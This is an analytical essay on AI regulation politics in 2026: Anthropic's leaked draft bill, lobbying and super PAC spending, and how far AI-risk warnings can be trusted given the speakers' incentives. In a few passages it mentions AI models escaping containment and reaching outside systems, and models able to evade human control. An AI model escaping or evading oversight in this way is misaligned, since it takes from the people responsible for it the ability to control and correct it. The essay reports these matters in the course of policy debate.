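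Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in the House in July. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier companies had offered, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because it gave the government almost no authority to write detailed rules and less emergency power to stop a model. He thought it was better on auditors' access to information and on keeping auditors in place continuously. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this comparison in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

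The draft was also lenient about who could be an evaluator. A developer could choose and pay its evaluator, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Bullock's worry that, without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

#### Did Anthropic change its mind about state laws?

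In June 2025 Amodei opposed the proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws, arguing that AI was moving too fast for it, and asked for a national transparency standard. The Senate removed the freeze the next month by 99 votes to 1. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* compares that statement with the company's October draft bill, which would have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not child-safety or civil-rights laws. Curi describes this as the kind of preemption the company had broadly opposed.

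Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, denied that the principle had changed. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces his reply at length. Cimino said that Anthropic had accepted since 2024 that Congress might override state safety laws, but only in exchange for "a very strong federal standard", and that any preemption should be narrow. He added that some members of Congress would not vote for a bill without preemption. He also said Anthropic would rewrite the draft bill to make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model.

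Cimino is right that Anthropic had never opposed preemption in all circumstances. The company had already stated its preference for federal rules when it endorsed SB 53. But the draft did not meet Anthropic's own condition for preemption, which was a very strong standard. The draft had weaker enforcement than the leading bill in Congress, and two of the areas it took from the states, disclosure and incident reporting, were the core of laws that Anthropic had helped to pass.

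A federal law that overrode state rules on outside evaluation could have stopped California from trying two approaches to it, even though the draft itself set hardly any standards for evaluators. AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would make AI auditors register with the state and follow rules on their independence. SB 813, also from 2025, originally let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and gave the developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits.

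By 30 November, Amodei was asking for a federal law that left states "largely free to adopt stronger protections", according to Common Dreams. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was meanwhile rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws. Congress was still divided on the question in early December, according to AP.

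#### The threshold of 50 deaths

Under the draft, as CNA describes it, the government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster that would kill or seriously injure over 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and to do so it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

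Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that the government could not regulate a model that might kill only a few people. This overstates the effect of the threshold, which limited the government's power to block a model. Developers would still have had to test their models and report incidents, and people could still have sued a company over a single death.

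Cimino replied that Anthropic had taken the threshold directly from California law, and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" it. The figures match SB 53, but California uses them to define the catastrophic risks that a company must plan for and describe in its safety framework. A high threshold there lets the company leave smaller disasters out of the framework. In Anthropic's draft, the threshold determined when the government could stop a model, and the government also had to show that the disaster was imminent. A regulator might have good evidence that a model was dangerous months before it could meet that test.

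The break-in at Hugging Face in July caused nothing close to $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths. Mowshowitz therefore argues that such thresholds would have triggered nothing, although any reasonable person would want the incident reported. Cimino replies that the draft required companies to report when a model broke out of containment and gained access to outside systems. That answers the point about reporting, but officials still could not have used the draft's emergency power to block OpenAI's agents unless they could show a court that a much larger disaster was imminent.

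Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, goes further, saying that the draft arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. In June the Commerce Department had used existing export controls to make Anthropic suspend its newest models. Cimino said that the draft would not replace export controls or other national security powers. This is hard to reconcile with the reported ban on suspension by any other agency, although the Commerce Department itself administers those export controls.

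Anthropic had an obvious reason to fear a government that could switch off its models, since the Pentagon had banned the company in February, before the Commerce Department acted against it. Bullock conceded that someone who took safety seriously might still want weaker emergency powers if they did not trust the president to use them fairly. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it worried about the government's ability to enforce rules on everybody. Both explanations could be true. In either case, the draft would have protected Anthropic from regulators rather than from start-ups, which fits the kind of capture that Wei and colleagues' experts feared.

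Bullock had become much harsher by 30 November. He told readers to judge Anthropic by its actions and said that "everything" in its lobbying record was consistent with wanting to race towards self-improving AI with as little democratic oversight as possible. "Everything" is too strong, because the company supported three state safety laws and opposed the ten-year freeze. But he proposed a good test, which is for someone to write the bill that Amodei's November essay describes and for Anthropic to then say publicly whether it supports it.

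### Lobbyists and election money

According to federal disclosures, OpenAI spent $1.76 million on lobbying in 2024 and Anthropic spent $720,000. Meta, which lobbies on many subjects besides AI, spent about $24 million. The AI companies have lobbied more since then. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Anthropic also spent at least $90,000 in California over a year to promote data centre development, an ordinary commercial aim that has little to do with catastrophic risk.

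Election spending was far larger. Two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, took opposite sides on AI regulation. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with money from Greg Brockman of OpenAI, his wife Anna, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It backs candidates who oppose having different AI rules in each state, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. Public First started a few months later to counter it and supports stricter regulation.

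| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Anthropic, Amodei and other supporters of AI safety |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

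These totals come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published days after the November elections. Counts of winners are a poor measure of influence, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats. Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost his congressional primary in June. But Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's AI law, both won seats with Public First's help.

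Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then backed state AI rules that its funders opposed. Its attack on Bores also angered many OpenAI employees, and Brockman cancelled a second gift of $25 million. Meta withdrew $25 million of the $65 million it had put into politics, according to a reporter's post that Mowshowitz quotes. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated from federal records that by late October only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The networks had apparently learned that voters disliked AI money.

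Anthropic's role is less direct than the phrase "Anthropic's super PAC" suggests. Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million. The company gave much larger sums to an associated non-profit, Public First Action, on the condition that they not be spent on elections. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that this group had raised $80 million before the election, half of it from Anthropic. The condition is weaker than it looks, because a gift that pays for research or staff frees other donors' money for campaigns.

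Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave to Leading the Future as an individual, and the company did not control the group. Still, his money helped pay for a campaign against Bores, who wrote a state safety law. Altman told Politico in the autumn that he wanted a "lighter touch regulatory stance", according to the Los Angeles Times. Bores, who is hardly neutral after that campaign, says that OpenAI's proposals are vague and that it ultimately wants to stop states from regulating. An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company had engaged with both parties and with state governments across the country.

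### Where strict rules would hurt rivals

Anthropic's long campaign for tighter controls on chip exports to China comes closest to the kind of capture Sacks describes. Wilcox (2026), a software engineer writing for The Blaze, notes that Amodei lobbied the Commerce Department, wrote a newspaper article and testified to Congress in favour of limiting sales of advanced chips. Wilcox thinks the company uses fear to disadvantage competitors, especially those that publish open-weight models. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek publish such models, and having fewer chips would make it harder for them to keep up with Claude.

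The commercial benefit is real and much easier to identify than any benefit from SB 53. But the controls do not stop an American start-up from training an open-weight model, and they may even leave more chips for it to buy. Many people with no shares in Anthropic also want the controls for national security reasons. According to Lau and colleagues, the Republican speaker of the House and the House Democratic leader both supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill in November 2026.

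Nvidia, which makes the chips, lobbied for the opposite policy. In December 2025, after months of effort by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped.

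## Can a warning be believed when the speaker may profit from it?

Anthropic stands to gain from US restrictions on chip exports to China and Nvidia stands to lose from them, so knowing who profits does not show which company is right. The same is true of warnings about catastrophe. A roofer who tells a homeowner that her roof is about to collapse may be right even though he wants the job of replacing it, but she needs to know whether he would have said the same about a sound roof.

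### How a motive weakens a warning

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that AI poses a serious danger, and then hears a company warn about it. Suppose also that the company would be 90% likely to warn if the danger were serious and, because warnings may be good for business, 60% likely to warn if it were not.

In 1,000 hypothetical worlds like this, the danger is serious in 200, and the company warns in 180 of those. The danger is not serious in the other 800, but the company still warns in 480 of them. A reader therefore hears a warning in 660 worlds, and the danger is serious in 180 of those, or 27%. The warning should raise the reader's estimate of the chance that the danger is serious from 20% to 27%.

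Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a danger is real, and the company would warn of it with a probability of 0.9 whether or not it is real. In 1,000 such cases, the reader would hear 180 true warnings and 720 false ones. Hearing a warning therefore leaves the reader's estimate at 20%, though the warning may still be true.

An outsider with nothing to sell might be less likely to speak up even about a real danger, since speaking up takes time and invites ridicule. Suppose she warns with a probability of 0.6 if the danger is serious and 0.1 if it is not. In 1,000 cases, 200 of them serious, she would give 120 true warnings and 80 false ones, so her warning raises the reader's estimate that the danger is serious from 20% to 60%. Her warning is stronger evidence than the company's because she rarely warns when the danger is not serious.

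Temperament, like money, can make a warning uninformative. A sincere pessimist who owns no shares but fears any new technology is no more useful as a witness than a salesman, because he would give the same warning whether or not the technology was dangerous.

Several witnesses who rely on the same sources also provide less evidence than the same number of independent witnesses. If a second outsider studied the question separately and reached the same view, the estimate would rise from 60% to 90%, but it should stay at 60% if she had only read the first outsider's book. Most real witnesses are partly independent, so their agreement should raise the estimate by a smaller amount.

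Nobody can measure these probabilities for a real company. The figure of 0.6 may be too high for Anthropic, whose warnings have led to delays and lost it political goodwill. It is easier to find people without the company's motive and ask what they think.

### What AI researchers told a survey

The largest such group is academic researchers. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys since 2016 of people who publish in the leading AI journals and conferences. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the results of the latest survey. The project collected the answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, according to the Czech technology site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

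One survey question was how likely advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The 1,489 people who answered gave a median of 10% and a mean of 18%, SMARTmania reports. More than half put the chance at 10% or higher, according to Astral Codex Ten, and 72% of respondents wanted AI safety research to have higher priority.

The question covered both extinction and futures in which people survive but permanently lose power, so the median for extinction alone could be lower. People often quote the result as a forecast of extinction. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), for example, Aaron Scher describes the median view as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that thinks superintelligence built with present methods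 would be catastrophic.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the same question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% in the 2023 survey. The median doubled while the mean hardly moved. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a small change in opinion can push the median from 5% to 10%. The wording of the question seems to matter less than one might expect. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that the 2023 survey worded the extinction question four ways and got similar medians.

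The low response rate is a bigger problem. Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2024 replied, so roughly 14,000 did not. The rate in 2023 was 15%, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). If researchers who worry about AI are more likely to answer a survey about it, the results will overstate how much the field worries.

If worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as unworried ones, a survey in which half the respondents gave at least 10% would mean that only a quarter of the whole field held that view. A participant in the online discussion *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* thought a threefold effect implausible, because the invitations had described a survey about "progress in AI" without mentioning danger. The largest differences in response rate between known groups, such as academics and industry researchers, were about 1.5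 to one. In the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 results, Korzekwa and his co-authors likewise found that most groups responded at similar rates. These findings are reassuring, but worried and unworried people of the same age and employer could still have replied at different rates.

Self-selection can be very strong when people know the subject in advance. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a Harvard event about AI's risks gave a median estimate of about 50% before the speakers began. That is ten times the median of the researchers in 2023, although the Harvard audience had to imagine that AI development continued unimpeded.

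Astral Codex Ten uses the 2024 survey to argue that experts outside the big companies are "just as concerned" as those inside, noting that most respondents were academics with no company affiliation. The headline figures combine academics with company staff, so they can show that the worry extends beyond the companies, but not that the two groups are equally worried. Even if a third of the respondents worked for AI companies and all of them put the risk at 10% or higher, more than a quarter of the other respondents would have had to do the same for the total to pass one half.

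Researchers who publish on AI are also not necessarily good at predicting it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points to an inconsistency in the 2023 answers. AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better than people, and also when they would be able to do every job. The two questions ought to have nearly the same answer, but the median date for tasks was 69 years earlier. A median of 10% from the same people is evidence that informed outsiders take the danger seriously, but it doesn't measure the danger. The answers also date from December 2024, long before the events of 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten, a new survey would find more concern, which is plausible but untested.

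Newer polls are much smaller. Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in early October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% somewhat plausible, and 7.8% not at all plausible. Nearly half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance of extinction or a comparable loss of control by 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology put it between 60% and 80%. Other respondents called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and a third group thought nobody knew enough to give a number.

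In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts consulted in late 2025 judged that, without new precautions, 18 of 24 types of risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. A financial loss of over $100 billion would count as a catastrophe, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. The experts took part in a Delphi study, in which people normally see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. This can correct careless mistakes, but it also means that the final answers are not 272 independent opinions.

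### Hinton, Bengio and the people who left

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Yann LeCun, are the best-known outsiders. Astral Codex Ten writes that neither man was affiliated with a major AI company. That is true of Bengio, but Hinton worked at Google for ten years before leaving in 2023. After that, he had less to gain from AI companies, and he already had more fame than a warning could bring him.

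In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review that many governments support. In March 2026 he told Canada's House of Commons that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon". He also runs LawZero, a non-profit he founded in 2025 to build safer AI, so he benefits if donors take the danger seriously, though he has no interest in selling a frontier model.

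Their fear is worth listening to because they understand how these systems learn. But LeCun understands the systems just as well and is not worried, so their expertise doesn't settle the matter.

The 10% figure appears suspiciously often. AI Impacts found it as a median, and SMARTmania quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who both give it as a minimum. People who talk to one another have probably settled on 10% as the usual way of saying that something is improbable but far too likely to ignore, though these may be separate judgements that happen to agree.

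Staff who were willing to lose money to speak are better evidence of sincerity. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares, according to Astral Codex Ten. After a public outcry, OpenAI said it would not take back former employees' vested shares, but he could not have known that when he refused. He later founded a non-profit that publishes forecasts about AI, and he thinks there is about an 80% chance that AI kills everyone.

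Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months there. Employees have to stay six months before they own any of their shares, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. He said, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He could have had both the money and the attention by waiting two more months.

Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, his former employer. A sceptic could say that he profits if his warning makes AI seem more powerful and raises the value of the whole industry. But he accused OpenAI too, and a government that believed him would probably slow the company down. That would normally lower the value of his shares, so he was speaking against his own interest.

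Coxon can tell the public only so much, however. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and code, not on safety. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, although he feared that it would. Many people call him a whistleblower, but he rejects the label because he revealed no secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. He mainly reported what his colleagues believe. He claims that executives phrase things carefully in the press "to sound sensible" and express more fear in private. If he is right, that is the opposite of what we would expect from a marketing campaign, though outsiders have only his word for the private conversations. His testimony is good evidence that people at the companies are afraid, but much weaker evidence that their fears are justified.

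Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour by AI, has published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her. SMARTmania notes that Palisade found its interviewees through personal contacts, that people with something to say were more likely to agree to take part, and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. The only interviewee from Anthropic, Jeffrey Ladish, also runs Palisade. The interviews show that such fears exist inside the companies, but not how common they are.

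### What the founders said before they had companies

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues that the leaders of AI companies were giving "the exact same warnings before they had AI companies", though his evidence varies in strength.

Sam Altman is the clearest case. In February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and asked governments to regulate it. At the time, he ran Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, but had no AI company of his own to promote. Only three months later, however, he emailed Elon Musk to propose an AI project, reasoning that if people were going to build the technology anyway, it would be better for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

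Musk said in October 2014 that "we are summoning the demon with artificial intelligence". He had invested in two AI companies, DeepMind and Vicarious, so Alexander is not quite right that Musk had no business ventures in AI at the time. Musk said he had invested to keep an eye on the technology, not to make money, and Google had bought DeepMind before he made the remark. Soon afterwards, he gave $10 million to AI safety research. It would be far-fetched to say that he called AI a demon to raise the price of his remaining investment.

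Besides the 2013 debate, Alexander cites a July 2017 podcast in which Dario Amodei said he feared an arms race between AI companies and hoped to make them cooperate. Amodei already worked at OpenAI, so the podcast doesn't show what he thought before he had a commercial interest, but it helps explain his 2026 proposals. Alexander also quotes a New Yorker article which reports that Amodei hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who in 2017 suggested a coalition of AI laboratories that would work with an international body. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. Amodei's call for the industry to slow down together therefore resembles something he wanted nine years earlier, before Anthropic existed.

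"The exact same warnings" is still too strong. The early statements were about the general danger of machines more capable than people, and none gave a forecast with a date, as Amodei did about the botnet.

Alexander's evidence is still a good reply to the claim that the founders invented their fear to sell products, but not to Richard Seymour's argument that sincere fear can serve a company. Altman's email shows how it can, since his fear of AI gave him a reason to start a company that has since become extremely valuable. Sincere fear can persuade investors and recruits better than feigned fear would.

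The founders' early statements also make their current warnings weaker evidence that present systems are dangerous. Someone who already feared superintelligence in 2013 would probably have issued some warning in 2026 whether the latest models were frightening or merely useful. The industry may also select for such people, since someone who thought in 2015 that AI would never amount to much had no reason to start an AI company. However, the founders expected AI to become very powerful when many experts did not, and that part of their forecast has held up well. This earns them some trust, though less on whether AI will escape control.

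### Shared money and shared friends

Sceptics reply that the supposed outsiders have ties to AI companies. Wilcox points out that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was an early investor in Anthropic and also helps fund the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which has placed reporters at the Guardian and Fast Company. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a longtime donor to groups that study existential risk, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud, led a larger round in 2022, although the administrators of his bankrupt company have since sold the stake.

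Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried supported effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and treats AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity. Moskovitz gives most of his money through a foundation that Holden Karnofsky co-founded. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works at the company. The foundation has also given grants to AI Impacts, which conducted the survey.

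These ties matter more than some safety advocates admit. A researcher whose salary comes from a donor with shares in Anthropic has a conflict of interest, even if the donor never mentions the company. But the order of events counts against the theory that the money is meant to help Anthropic. Moskovitz's foundation was funding research on AI risk by 2015, six years before Anthropic existed, and it gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. A simpler explanation is that people who were already worried about AI funded research on it and then invested in the company that seemed most careful.

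Shared beliefs are a more serious problem than shared money. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) collects complaints that researchers on AI's present harms make about people who fear extinction. One is that those people form a closed group, mostly highly educated white men from a few elite universities, with the same blind spots. Those who fear extinction reply that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe. They are right that whether an argument is sound does not depend on who makes it, but a reader who relies on their testimony has good reason to ask how many independent sources it comes from.

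Coxon's background shows how much overlap there can be. As a schoolboy he read *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that influenced many people in the field. He later lived in a London house where Logan Graham, now a senior researcher at Anthropic, came to parties, and which Amodei's current chief of staff once visited. Hindustan Times reports that three of the six members of his mathematics Olympiad team went to work for AI laboratories, and that one of them, Joe Benton, left Anthropic's safety team for METR in August 2026 with a warning of his own. Coxon and Benton therefore probably shouldn't count as independent witnesses.

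METR has close ties to the companies it examines. Ajeya Cotra, who works there, is married to Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Astral Codex Ten had listed Christiano among the experts who left the companies. He did leave OpenAI in 2021, but he no longer belongs on that list because he is now on its board.

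On 5 November METR published a report on how fast AI was developing at Anthropic. Four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks there and concluded that the pace was very roughly double that of earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models. One co-author received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR now requires staff in that position to withdraw from the work. It takes no money from AI laboratories and reported that none of its employees owned Anthropic shares, but it depends on the company for access. Anthropic also removed the most important evidence from the published report, saying competitors could use it, so for now readers have to rely on METR's judgement about data they cannot see.

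OpenAI later published more data about its own work and, on a similar measure, found only a small increase in the rate of progress. A company trying to look as powerful as possible would be unlikely to publish that, but OpenAI might have wanted to look less alarming after the events of the summer. Because the same result can help one commercial motive and hurt another, it is hard to say how much to discount what either company says.

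The charge of a coordinated campaign rests mainly on what happened after Coxon resigned. Wilcox says that DEY, a communications firm, was seeking interviews for Coxon the next day and had also worked with well-known people connected to groups like MIRI. Coxon told Hindustan Times that he had decided on his own to leave and then asked friends and people in the AI safety community for advice. They spread his statements quickly.

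Coxon's publicity was probably less spontaneous than it looked, but that does not show that the resignation was a stunt. Frances Haugen, who leaked Facebook's internal research in 2021, also had professional help with publicity, and her documents were genuine. The suggestion that the campaign served the largest AI companies is harder to believe. MIRI wants those companies to stop building superintelligence, and Coxon accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives two months before the company sold shares to the public.

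The rewards of speaking out deserve some weight. Big Technology mentions book deals and jobs, but adds that they do not invalidate the warnings. Coxon could not have counted on such rewards. He was surprised when his resignation post got more than 115 million views within days, and most people who resign over a principle get no such attention. The incentive is stronger for people who already work full time on warning the public, because their organisations need donors who believe in the danger. MIRI would very probably warn of catastrophe whatever the latest models were like, so a new warning from it should barely change a reader's estimate of the danger unless its arguments are convincing.

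### The interests of people who deny the danger

According to Hindustan Times, Jensen Huang of Nvidia said he admired Coxon's courage but questioned his claims about the future, and called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips if governments limited the training of AI models.

Suppose a chip company would deny the danger with a probability of 0.9 if the danger were not serious and 0.8 if it were. A reader who put the chance of serious danger at 20% should lower that estimate only to 18% on hearing the denial. Huang's denial is therefore poor evidence, though he may be right. If the same company warned of the danger instead, the reader should raise the estimate from 20% to 33%, more than after the AI company's warning in the earlier example, because a chip company has so little reason to give such a warning.

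LeCun has a similar conflict. Astral Codex Ten notes that he runs an AI company worth $3 billion. It is developing an alternative to the language models that his competitors sell, so he benefits if investors think those models are neither dangerous nor the future of AI. He told TVW that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger". Marc Andreessen and Andrew Ng also have a conflict, because they invest in start-ups.

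However, if Amodei's long-held beliefs count in his defence, so should LeCun's. LeCun was already arguing in 2019, years before he founded his company, that people had no reason to fear a takeover by machines, although he worked for Facebook at the time. He is very likely sincere. Anyone who dismisses Amodei because he sells Claude should also dismiss LeCun and Huang. Journalists can have conflicts of interest too. The parent organisation of Mother Jones, for example, is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the magazine discloses.

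The most useful critics of the warnings are therefore those with no chips or models to sell. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, used to be a safety engineer at OpenAI. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, she objects that scientific claims have to be falsifiable and that those that aren't resemble religious arguments. This is a good objection to a bare percentage, since a 10% chance of extinction is compatible with anything that happens short of extinction. It applies equally to an estimate near zero. It is less damaging to forecasts with a date and a specific event, such as Amodei's about the botnet.

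The same article quotes Eric Xing, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University with doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, who thinks that an AI system's attempt to make a deadly virus would probably fail. He knows far more about biology than most people who give percentages. But he is less of an outsider than his title suggests, because he also heads a university in Abu Dhabi that trains its own language models, and he co-founded a company that applies AI to biology.

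Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, come closer to having no commercial stake in AI. They have no AI company to protect, although they have a book and a newsletter for readers who are tired of hype. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their paper, argues that AI will spread through the economy over decades and that people can keep control of it much as they have with earlier technologies.

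## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

A warning can be sincere, and even true, and still do harm if it makes people neglect something more urgent. Many critics who have no stake in an AI company object to talk of extinction for this reason.

### The claim in 2023 and in 2026

The best-known version of this argument was a response to a March 2023 letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risk, asked for a six-month pause in training. The letter's first footnote cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models, usually called "Stochastic Parrots". Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, criticized the letter three days later in a statement for Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023). They wrote that "it is dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled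 utopia or apocalypse."

They listed harms that the letter had ignored: companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data to build products that enriched a few firms, synthetic media were reproducing prejudice and making information less reliable, and power was becoming more concentrated. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have". That August, in Scientific American, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna added wrongful arrests, surveillance, deepfake pornography and wage theft through management software.

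The claim returned after Coxon's resignation in September 2026. Branko Marcetic writes in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) that people are "so fixated" on hypothetical superintelligent agents that they forget what error-ridden AI does now. He cites a CNN report that an American military analyst used a chatbot in the spring to write a report on a Chinese ship's cargo, and the chatbot falsely said the cargo included parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Planes had already taken off to intercept the ship when officials noticed the mistake. Marcetic points out that a war between the two countries could turn nuclear, so his example of a present harm also shows how AI could contribute to a catastrophe.

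In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the British campaign Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) suggests that people might suspect the companies of "masking everyday harms" such as copyright theft, bias and environmental damage. But he also calls the existential threat "very real", and mentions bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure. He mainly complains that exaggeration makes serious risks harder to believe, which is almost the opposite of saying that they get too much attention. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* adds lost jobs and data centres' heavy energy use to the list of harms. It quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London and fears that people who regulate "a future fantasy" will give up on governing the technology they have.

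Critics sometimes mean that the public stops caring about present harms, and sometimes that lawmakers stop acting on them. Either could happen without the other. For example, voters might keep worrying about deepfakes while their legislature spends its whole session on superintelligence.

### Does the public stop caring?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction draws the public's attention away from present harms. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 on 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The first used 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

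Some participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the quality of the writing would not vary by topic. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened.

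The headlines about extinction raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the headlines affected people's ratings of present harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of present harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
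| They are likely (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| They would matter (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, some results will look significant by chance, so they also calculated stricter significance levels to correct for this. By that standard, only the 0.18 effect in the first experiment is clearly more than chance. It counts against the critics, because reading about extinction made people slightly more likely to believe that AI could cause present harms too.

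The fall of 0.42 is the only result that favours the critics. After the correction, it narrowly missed the usual cut-off for significance (p = 0.051, against 0.05), which alone is not enough reason to dismiss it. A better reason to doubt it is that the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The published figures for that experiment imply a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A small distracting effect is still possible, but one as large as the second experiment suggested is unlikely.

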